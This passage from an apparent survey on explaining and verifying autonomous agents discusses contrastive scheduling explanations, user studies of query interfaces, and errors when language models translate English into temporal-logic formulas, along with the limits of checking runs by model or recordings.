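Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, explain a decision by forcing the agent to do the opposite. If a manager asks why a nurse, Zelda, has Saturday off, their program forbids that choice, solves the scheduling problem again and lists the rules that the new schedule breaks. The same method could explain the wet robot's detour by closing the dryer and showing that the robot would then break the drying clause. It also works with rewards. With a penalty of 4 for charging wet, closing the dryer lowers the best return from 3 to 2, because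 the penalty is larger than the reward lost on the detour's three extra steps.

Twelve people read two of these explanations, and for each one, nine said that it made sense at first reading. Nobody tested what they had understood. For the second explanation, the search had stalled, so the program stopped it and used the latest schedule it had found. The explanation still included the claim that "all possible schedules would violate policies", although the program had not ruled out a schedule that broke no rules.

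The largest of these studies, by Fouilhé and colleagues, compared two ways of asking about conflicts between goals. Participants tried to maximise a score by planning a family's afternoon around 19 goals that couldn't all be met. Of the 131 participants, 65 chose questions from a menu and 66 could ask a language model in their own words.

The chat group did not plan measurably better than the menu group. It scored an average of 20.8 out of 27, compared with 20.5, and the scores varied enough to be compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 1.8. The chat group did rate the explanations significantly more helpful. Within that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but more motivated people may have done both.

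### Language models as translators

A language model can translate a designer's English into a formula and a formula back into English, which seems to remove the need to read logic. Fouilhé and colleagues built both kinds of translator with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated model, and also used it to interpret people's questions. They checked 100 questions by hand, and the model had identified both the type of question and the goal in 91 of them. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 84% and 95%.

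That figure measures how well the model sorts a question into a known type, which is easier than writing a formula. Fouilhé and colleagues switched off the translator from English to logic during the study so that everyone would work on the same problem. They also didn't measure how often the English explanations were correct. If a model translated each clause correctly 91% of the time, with independent errors, it would get a three-clause formula entirely right only about 75% of the time.

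Their system can translate a formula back into English for the user. Given "deliver p2 before p0", where p0 and p2 are packages, it replies that p0 must not be delivered until p2 has been. This helps if the model has confused the packages, but it can't expose a misunderstanding that is present in both the request and the reply. A designer might ask the wet robot not to charge until it is dry, and a model might write ¬charge U dry. Translated back, this becomes "the robot doesn't charge until it is dry", which matches the request. But the formula also requires the robot to become dry eventually, which neither English sentence mentions.

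A second paraphrase is weak evidence because the model can make the same mistake in both directions. A program that checks runs against the formula gives an independent test. For example, it can report that a run in which the robot stays wet and never charges violates the formula, and the designer can decide whether that run should count as a violation.

Specialists need such tests too. Amitai and colleagues illustrate the operator G ("always") with two clips, one in which a car stays in lane 1 for all three frames and one in which it leaves in the last frame. They write that the second clip satisfies "always lane 1" and the first does not. This is backwards, and any monitor would have caught the error.

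### What the checks still need

Checking satisfiability, checking entailment and comparing formulas require no model of the environment, but they do require background facts, such as *dry* being the opposite of *wet*. Checking what a robot can or will do requires either a model of its environment or recordings. If a map leaves out a puddle, a proof based on that map that the robot never charges while wet may not hold in the real building.

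Recordings have a different weakness because they can miss rare mistakes. If a robot makes a mistake on one run in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that 1,000 recordings contain it. A designer would need about 30,000 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing it once. When ASQ-IT finds no clip of a car crashing, the car may never crash, or the library may be too small to include a crash.

Someone also has to recognise an unwanted run, which is impossible if the program displays only the recorded propositions and none of them reflects the problem. ASQ-IT shows video, so a designer who searches for clips of the robot charging may notice that it is dripping, even though no proposition records it.
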